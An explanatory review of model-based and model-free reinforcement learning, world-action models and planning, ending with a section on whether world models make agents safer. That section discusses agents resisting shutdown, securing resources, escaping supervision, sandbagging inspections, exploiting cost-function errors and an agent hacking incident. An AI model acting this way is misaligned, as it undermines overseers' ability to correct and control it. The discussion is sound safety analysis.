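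On Ant, a simulated four-legged body, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps as the model-free method SAC did after 3 million. Across the tasks, MBPO's final performance was similar to that of the best model-free methods. When Janner and colleagues gave SAC a similarly high number of updates per real step, but no imagined data, it learned only slightly faster. On Hopper, a one-legged body, single-step model rollouts provided much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning.

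MBPO uses its model only in training. An agent that plans as it acts can also keep its rollouts short by ending each with a learned value estimate, as MuZero does. Frequent replanning helps too, but the first action of every plan still depends on the whole forecast, so an agent that replans at each step may make the same mistake each time.

### Atari with two hours of play

The Atari 100k benchmark tests how well agents learn from little experience. An agent gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play. Researchers convert its score in each game to

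(agent − random play) / (human − random play),

so 1 means human level. In Boxing, random play scores 0.1 and a human 12.1, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). An agent with 82 points therefore gets 6.8. A few such games can lift an agent's mean above 1 even if it loses to people in most of the others, so researchers also report the median and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs.

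*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first agent whose mean and median scores across Atari games beat human level after two hours of play. Like MuZero, it learns a model and searches through it before each action. DQN, an early model-free agent, had reached a similar mean score with 500 times as much data.

Two years later, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) reached human level with BBF, a model-free agent described in *Bigger, Better, Faster*. BBF learns action values with a much larger network than earlier agents of its kind and updates the network eight times per action. So much training on so little data would normally make the network fit its earliest experience too closely. BBF counters this by shrinking the network's weights and periodically resetting part of the network towards random values. It also starts by learning from rewards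 over ten steps, which is fast but less accurate, and gradually reduces the number of steps to three. Its interquartile mean was similar to EfficientZero's, and it took at most a quarter of the running time.

| Agent | Searches before acting? | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero (2021) | Yes | 1.90 | 1.16 |
| BBF (2023) | No | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | Yes | 2.43 | 1.29 |

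BBF's figures come from a comparison in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). *EfficientZero V2* (2024) reports the highest scores, although it needs fewer search simulations than the original EfficientZero. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still ranked EfficientZero V2 first in July 2025.

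The latest model-free result doesn't overtake the planner. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, averaged the value estimates of five BBF networks. With two updates per action, this raised the interquartile mean from 0.84 to 0.96 but used about eight times the compute. BBF had already reached 1.045 with eight updates per action. So the planner's lead is small, and the original EfficientZero played under altered rules.

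BBF also owes something to prediction. As an additional training task, its network predicts the representations of future states, though the agent never uses these predictions to choose an action. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that such representations are the real benefit of learning a model. Their agent, MR.Q, encodes a state and action together as z and trains the encoder by reducing, in simplified form,

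(zᵀw − r)² + λ‖zᵀW − z′‖².

The first term is the error in predicting the reward r, and the second is the error in predicting the next state's representation, z′. A model-free algorithm then learns values and a policy from these representations, without imagined rollouts or search. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if values are a weighted sum of the numbers in z, learning them directly and calculating them from a learned model give the same solution. MR.Q was competitive with DreamerV3 and other general methods across 118 tasks, and it trained and ran much faster than the model-based methods.

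On Atari, however, good representations don't seem to be enough to match DreamerV3, which practises in imagination. On the 100k benchmark, *NASDAQ* (2026) gives MR.Q a mean score of 0.91 and DreamerV3 1.25. With 10 million frames per game, *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports a mean of 2.54 for its own model-free agent, which also learns from latent dynamics, and 3.74 for DreamerV3. These agents differ in many ways, but the results suggest that practising in imagination helps. Search may help further when data are scarce. On simulated bodies controlled from camera images, EfficientZero V2, which uses search, scored 45 per cent higher than DreamerV3 after 100,000 to 200,000 steps.

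### Robots that predict actions and outcomes together

World-action models learn to act and to predict in one system. Zhu explains the connection in terms of probability. If h is everything the robot has observed and been told to do, a is an action and o′ is the next observation, then

P(a, o′ | h) = P(a | h) × P(o′ | h, a).

The first factor on the right is a policy and the second is a world model. The left side also factors into P(o′ | h) × P(a | h, o′), which means predicting what will happen and then working out which action would cause it.

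Suppose a robot pushes a cup in 80 per cent of its recordings, and the cup slides after 90 per cent of the pushes and in 10 per cent of the other cases. The cup then slides in 74 per cent of all recordings, and the robot pushed it in 97 per cent of those. To compare pushing with not pushing, a planner needs the 90 and 10 per cent figures, because the 74 and 97 per cent figures also depend on how often the people controlling the robot happened to push.

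Some world-action models use prediction only as a training signal. *La-JEPA* (Clémente, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns to predict V-JEPA features of future frames while it learns to act, then skips the prediction when it runs. Without this training, its success rate was 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points lower on two simulated benchmarks and their harder variants. On one variant the drop was 2.9 points, not much more than the 2.2-point variation between training runs. The choice of features mattered far more, since replacing the V-JEPA features with features from a video generator's compressor lowered the success rate on the same variant by 28.4 points.

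In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder, world model and policy together, using SIGReg to prevent representation collapse. The resulting system can act directly or plan. When it plans, the policy proposes an action chunk, the world model predicts the result, and the policy proposes the next chunk from that prediction. LeWAM builds several plans this way and adjusts each by gradient descent to bring its predicted end closer to the goal, with a penalty that keeps it near the policy's proposals. The robot carries out five actions from the best plan, then replans.

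Success on simulated tasks that involve a lot of contact rose from 28.6 per cent with earlier JEPA planning to 89.7 per cent. On four tasks with goals 100 steps away, LeWAM averaged 46.2 per cent and LeWorldModel 10.9 per cent. LeWAM's success rate ranged from 82 per cent at moving a cube to 3 per cent at a puzzle with interacting buttons.

LeWAM has a trained policy and LeWorldModel doesn't, so these gains don't show that planning beats acting directly. Fu and colleagues tested the same network with planning and with direct action on goals 25 steps away. The figures are success rates in per cent.

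| Task | Acting directly | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| Moving a cube | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Scene with a drawer, window and buttons | 88.0 | 93.3 |
| Button puzzle | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Average | 86.7 | 91.5 |

Most of LeWAM's success comes from its policy. Planning helped considerably on Push-T, where the training data came from noisy, non-expert behaviour, but it barely helped on the cube and puzzle tasks.

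Planning with LeWAM was also much faster than usual, taking 16 to 21 milliseconds per plan on a data-centre processor, compared with 414 to 771 for LeWorldModel. Slowness is therefore becoming a weaker objection to planning, at least with small models.

Fu and colleagues tested LeWAM on a physical robot arm only as a direct policy, so the experiment provides no evidence about planning on real robots. LeWAM succeeded in 30 of 90 trials across three tasks, compared with 35 for Diffusion Policy, a standard imitation method, and 26 for π0.5, a much larger vision-language-action model adapted to the tasks. With only 30 trials per task, these differences are too small to rank the methods.

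### Why planners benefit from a policy

A planner that starts from random actions will try many that are rare in the recordings, and the world model is least reliable for those actions, as with MuZero. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a different model, from Nvidia, that is also called LeWAM. The team trained it on about 200 human demonstrations per task. When the planner searched over raw actions, it found plans that worked only in the model.

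They solved this by searching over the policy's random input. The policy turns a list of random numbers into actions, and the same list always gives the same actions in the same situation. The planner tries different lists, so it considers only actions that the policy might have produced. This improved performance in the simulator, but it probably also limits what planning can discover, since the planner can't find a good action that the policy would never produce.

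*Policy-Guided World Model Planning for Language-Conditioned Visual Navigation* (Chahe and Zhou, 2026) compared four ways of choosing a robot's route from camera images and an instruction. The table gives the average distance between the endpoints of the chosen and recorded routes, using V-JEPA 2 features.

| Method | Error at the end of the route |
|---|---|
| Planning from an uninformed start | 3.29 m |
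| Policy alone | 3.02 m |
| Policy proposals ranked by the world model | 2.87 m |
| Planning that starts from the policy's proposals | 2.88 m |

Planning alone did worst, and ranking a few proposals helped about as much as refining them. The policy alone was the most accurate over single steps. But all the differences are modest, and Chahe and Zhou measured them against recordings, so the results don't show how often a robot would have reached its destination.

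For longer tasks, an agent can reduce compounding error by making fewer predictions. In *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models*, Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues (2026) trained a world model to predict the result of a whole skill, such as stacking one block on another. Each skill consists of 256 motor commands, so a task with 14 skills requires 14 predictions instead of 3,584. The policy isn't given the goal. Instead, the planner chooses which skills to use and in what order, so the agent can pursue new goals without retraining the policy.

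With hand-written labels for the skills, the planner succeeded in over 90 per cent of simulated block tasks that needed up to six skills. Beyond six, the main difficulty was the number of possible sequences rather than the model's accuracy. Much of the labels' advantage came from rules specifying which skills were possible in each situation. With learned codes instead of labels, the best version reached between half and three quarters of the success rate achieved with labels on tasks of two to five skills.

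### Language agents that simulate before they act

A language agent can use a world model that predicts in words what each action would do. Suppose the agent is ordering a train ticket and could click "Confirm" or "Review order". Before clicking, it writes a short prediction of the page that would follow each choice, perhaps that "Confirm" would charge the card immediately and "Review order" would show the date and price. It then scores the predicted pages for progress towards the goal, clicks the button with the better score and compares the real page with its prediction. WebDreamer, a web agent from 2024, worked this way, using a general language model to make the predictions.

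Predicting the effect of code requires more precision. If x is the list [1, 2], the line "y = x" makes y another name for the same list. Appending 3 to y also changes x to [1, 2, 3], which a programmer would miss if they expected y to be a copy. Meta trained its Code World Model, a language model released in 2025, on records of running Python programs that included the values of variables after each line. Predicting what code will do is most useful when running it would be slow or dangerous, because an agent can just run a test that takes a second and harms nothing.

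Simulation also uses computation that the agent could use for ordinary reasoning. An agent that proposes three actions in one call to the model, simulates each for two steps and scores each result makes 1 + 6 + 3 = 10 calls per decision. A fair test would give an agent that doesn't simulate the same amount of computation to reason for longer or compare several answers. If that agent did as well, the benefit would come from the extra computation and not from predicting consequences.

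*Tycho* (2026) compared agents with and without a coded world model on 25 ARC-AGI-3 games. It tested three ways of maintaining the model, and the best raised the benchmark score by 9.4 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.0 to 15.8. The agent using that method beat the agent without a model on 11 games, tied on 11 and lost on 3. The other two methods gained 6.3 and 4.0 points, but both intervals included zero. The score doesn't adjust for computation, so part of the gain could come from extra thinking. In Rodionov's experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the public games without having to write a simulator. A strong agent may therefore benefit from a coded model mainly in games that it can't work out in words.

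### When each approach wins

Acting directly is better when the task stays the same and practice or demonstrations are plentiful. The agent can then learn good responses in advance, which leaves a planner little to improve, as with LeWAM and the cube. A policy is also safer where contact makes long predictions unreliable and the robot has to react within milliseconds.

Planning beats acting directly when the goal changes faster than anyone can retrain a policy, or when real attempts use enough resources to justify minutes of computation. It needs a model that is accurate for the actions it considers and a score that reflects real progress, and few current systems have both far from their training data. When systems do have both, the strongest results come from agents that also have a policy. EfficientZero V2 and LeWAM both use a policy to suggest actions and a model to choose among them,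 so in practice the decision is often how much search to add to a policy.

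## Would an explicit world model make an agent safer?

A planner that can reject an action because it predicts the action won't finish the task could also reject one because it predicts the action will hurt somebody. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) proposed agents that act only by searching for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. That cost combines the outcome's distance from the goal with guardrail costs, which are fixed terms that penalise dangerous states. The agent can't unlearn these terms because they lie outside the parts of it that learn.

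LeCun contrasts this design with language models, which developers make safer mainly by fine-tuning. In a February 2026 post, reproduced in the blog article *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he called language models intrinsically unsafe because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. An agent of LeCun's design would have to pursue its assigned goal and obey the guardrails "by construction".

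### How a guardrail rules out a plan

Suppose a household robot has to carry a hot pan to the table while a child plays on the floor. The world model predicts the states s₁ to sₙ along each route, and the robot calculates

total cost = T(sₙ) + G(s₁) + … + G(sₙ).

The task cost, T, is low if the food reaches the table hot. The guardrail cost, G, is 100 if the pan burns someone and 0 otherwise. LeCun applies guardrails to every predicted state because a plan that ends well can still pass through a dangerous state.

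| Plan | Task cost | Predicted chance of a burn | Average total | Worst-case total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight past the child | 2 | 10% | 12 | 102 |
| Round the table | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave the pan on the stove | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The guardrail makes the robot go round the table instead of walking straight past the child. But if a chair blocks the longer route, a robot that plans for the average case will still take the pan past the child, since 12 is less than 20, while one that plans for the worst case will leave the pan where it is. LeCun's slides allow either kind of planning. Worst-case planning is safer here, but it might prevent the robot from ever moving a pan if it had to account for every conceivable accident.

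The guardrail also depends on the world model's predictions. If the real chance of a burn is 10 per cent but the model predicts 2 per cent, the robot calculates an average cost of 4 for the direct route and takes it, even though the guardrail is still in place. LeCun's slides list planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve.

The 2022 design has two further gaps. First, the configurator, the module that adapts the agent to each task, can change how much each cost term counts. It needs this ability because the fixed costs include one for wielding dangerous tools, and a robot that cooks has to hold a knife. But even a cost that cannot be retrained may have no effect if its weight is close to zero. Second, when the agent performs a practised skill in Mode-1, it uses neither the world model nor the cost. A robot that learned to carry pans in an empty kitchen might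 repeat the habit with a child in the way, unless something prompted it to plan.

### Byrnes's critique

Even if an agent's world model predicts perfectly, someone has to write the cost function that the agent minimizes. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that nobody knows how to do this for a highly capable agent. LeCun's 2022 paper suggests drives such as hunger, pain, curiosity and pleasure at human joy, but it doesn't explain how to turn them into a function that would make the agent kind or keep it under human control.

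Some of these drives could set the agent against people. A robot that wants a full battery and expects that people may not recharge it has a reason to secure its own power supply, and a curious one has a reason to escape supervision if people give it nothing new to do. For almost any goal, an agent is more likely to succeed if it stays switched on, gains resources and prevents others from changing its goals, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence. Byrnes argues that removing the three selfish drives wouldn't be enough, because an agent may need curiosity to learn and because even a wish to design a better solar cell creates the same incentives. Treating the agent well wouldn't be enough either. People with hunger, pain and curiosity often make good colleagues, but most of them also care about others for their own sake, and an agent without that motive might cooperate only while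 doing so served its goals.

The social drives are supposed to provide this motive. Since the 2022 paper gives no method, Byrnes imagines one. People watch video from the robot and rate each frame for whether nearby humans are happy, in pain or praising the robot. A network learns to predict the ratings, and the developers freeze it and install it as part of the intrinsic cost. But people strapped to beds, on heroin drips and thanking the robot, might get excellent ratings. Byrnes doesn't predict this particular outcome, but he sees no strong reason to expect the agent to avoid every outcome like it.

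It is hard for the rating network to extend people's labels to scenes unlike any in its training data, and for the critic to estimate the future cost of plans that nobody has tried. Planning makes their errors more dangerous because the agent searches for low-cost plans, and a plan may be assigned a low cost only because one of the networks is wrong about it. This is model exploitation again, except that the agent exploits errors in the estimated cost instead of the world model. Further experience can correct errors in a world model, but not those in a frozen rating network.

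A reader objected that LeCun's cost module would receive the world model's latent representation rather than raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might reduce one of the two problems, but pointed out that latent states would be harder for people to label and could change meaning as the world model kept learning. For example, a guardrail might rely on a number that represents the distance to the nearest person. If further training made that number represent the room's brightness instead, the guardrail would stop working. Freezing the encoder would prevent this, but the agent could not then learn new ways to represent the world.

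Another remedy is to penalise plans that are too unusual, much as Dreamer 4 and LeWAM keep their agents near recorded behaviour. Byrnes sees some promise in this but expects the obvious versions to stop an agent from making new connections or doing research. This would matter much less for a kitchen robot than for an AI scientist. The critique is therefore weaker for machines with narrow jobs, where engineers can list most of the dangers, than for the human-level systems that LeCun ultimately wants to build.

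Byrnes also objects to leaving the problem until later. The existence of kind people suggests a solution is possible, but developers might learn to build the rest of the agent first and publish the method before anyone knows how to give it good motives.

### LeCun's replies

LeCun doesn't seem to have answered Byrnes point by point. In his 2024 slides, he proposes to solve alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals people intend, by trial and error in sandboxes (isolated test environments). He also compares writing objectives to making laws. But legislators amend laws when people find loopholes, while the design in his 2022 paper would protect the intrinsic cost from outside changes as well as from learning. Developers would therefore have to find the loopholes before releasing the agent.

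LeCun remains confident despite recent incidents. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports his view of several cases of AI agents misbehaving, including the hacking of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky sandboxes, adding that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them. Byrnes could accept most of that. Trial and error is only as safe as the sandbox, and an agent that minimizes a stated cost also does exactly what it was asked, including anything its designers forgot to forbid.

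At an event in Seoul in October, LeCun said that better architecture and safety engineering could control the risks, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026). *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) adds that LeCun considered AI development safer than building jets, given proper standards, and expected progress to be too gradual for a system to take over suddenly. Gradual progress would give developers more chances to correct a bad cost function, but they would still have to work out how to write a good one. The comparison with jets also sets a demanding standard, because aircraft engineers can write equations for how a plane responds to its controls and check a controller against them.

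### Proving that a plan is safe

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this kind of checking to AI in general. Their approach has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, a safety specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier tries to prove that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification in the world model, or at least to put a limit on the probability that it doesn't. The system can remain a black box because the proof concerns what it does.

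Without a world model, a verifier can check only rules about outputs, such as a maximum speed for the robot's arm. To check a rule against burning anyone, it needs a prediction of where the pan and the child will be. The agent can also satisfy the specification completely, unlike a cost function that it tries to reduce indefinitely, so it gains nothing from ever stranger plans once it has done so. But someone still has to define harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this gets harder as a system's work becomes more open-ended.

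Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide. A trained black-box simulator, which would include Dreamer and most JEPA models, is only one level above having no world model. Higher levels include causal models that experts have checked in full and models that a proof connects to the laws of physics. An accurate model of people's behaviour would probably be too complicated to check, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that a plan is safe for a whole set of possible behaviours. If a child can move at 2 metres per second and a robot needs half a second to stop, the robot can allow for a metre of movement in any direction without predicting what the child will do. In a crowded kitchen, however, it might find no plan it could prove safe.

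The main objection is that a proof about a model says nothing about what the model gets wrong. If the probability of an error is at most ε at each step, a plan that is certain to be safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

over n steps. LeCun used the same formula to argue that language models can't stay accurate. For a robot that takes ten steps a second, with ε at one in a million, the guarantee is about 96 per cent after an hour and 75 per cent after eight. The real chance may be much better, since most errors harm nobody. It may also be worse if engineers measured ε on ordinary recordings, because a planner tends to choose the very actions about which its model is wrong.

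Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the verifier can take the model's uncertainty into account, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous system needs to understand only one route to its goal, while a guarantee has to cover every route the system might take. The system's knowledge might also be in a form that nobody could check.

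The approach already works for some aircraft and vehicle controllers, because engineers can describe their surroundings. For broader settings, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still described world models with formal guarantees as challenging to construct. LeCun said in Seoul that AI can now prove theorems, while robots struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. This suggests that the verifier may be ready long before the world model.

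### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and is one of Dalrymple's co-authors, would rather build a system that doesn't pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, argues that training agents tends to favour self-preservation, which could bring powerful agents into conflict with people. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that combines a world model, which generates theories about what causes what, with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions.

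One use would be to block dangerous actions by other AI systems. Suppose the data, D, support two theories about the child in the kitchen. With probability 0.9 the child will stay put, and carrying the pan past would cause a burn 1 per cent of the time. With probability 0.1 the child will run after a ball, and the figure is 50 per cent. The Scientist AI would combine them:

P(burn | action, D) = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059.

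If people had set the limit at 1 per cent, the program would block the action. It would have allowed the action if it had relied only on its single best guess, that the child will stay put.

LeCun disagrees with Bengio about goals. In the February post, LeCun wrote that no system can do anything useful without an objective, and recommended giving AI systems goals with guardrails. But the two positions overlap. The Scientist AI would still have a training objective, and once it can block actions, people have to choose what counts as harm and how much risk to allow, much as they would for LeCun's guardrails. It could also become part of an agent if a program repeatedly asked it which action would best achieve some goal, so its safety depends partly on who uses it.

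Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. It began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), which describes the system as still in development. In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune that he was "very confident" that AI without hidden goals is possible. By July, LawZero had produced a formal safety case, a structured argument that the design would be safe, which Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presents as support for using the system to monitor other models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that making such a system honest requires changing only the training objective and how training works with it. A safety case can show that a system would be honest if the case's assumptions held, but not how accurately a trained version would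 predict harm. An honest predictor with a poor world model would still approve dangerous actions.

### Reading the model

Richens and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a capable agent must contain a world model, so inspectors might extract it and look for dangerous errors. But their method infers the model from the agent's choices and recovers only the probabilities of moving between states that the inspectors have already defined. A real environment, such as a kitchen, has far too many states to test one by one. An agent that deliberately chose badly during an inspection would also give the inspectors a false model.

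A separate world model doesn't have to be extracted from the rest of the agent, but it isn't necessarily readable. None of LeWorldModel's 192 numbers has a label, and researchers could barely recover a cube's orientation from them. A guardrail that depended on which way a knife was pointing might therefore be unreliable. Researchers can probe only for properties they think to look for, and decoding the prediction into an image leaves out anything the decoder can't reproduce.

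Separating the world model from the critic still has practical benefits. Byrnes notes that even if both are masses of uninterpretable numbers, it helps to know where each is stored, what it does and how it learns. Engineers can run a proposed plan through the world model before a robot moves, record the predicted cost and compare the prediction with what happened. They can also replace a faulty world model without retraining the critic, or test the critic on imagined accidents. All of this is much harder with a single network that maps images to movements.

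Even a perfectly readable world model would show what an agent expects to happen, but not its goals. Better predictions prevent accidents that happen because the agent failed to foresee something, such as a child running into its path. They also make the agent better at achieving its objective, whatever that is. A model that predicts how people react could help a robot avoid frightening them, but it could also help the robot persuade them not to switch it off.
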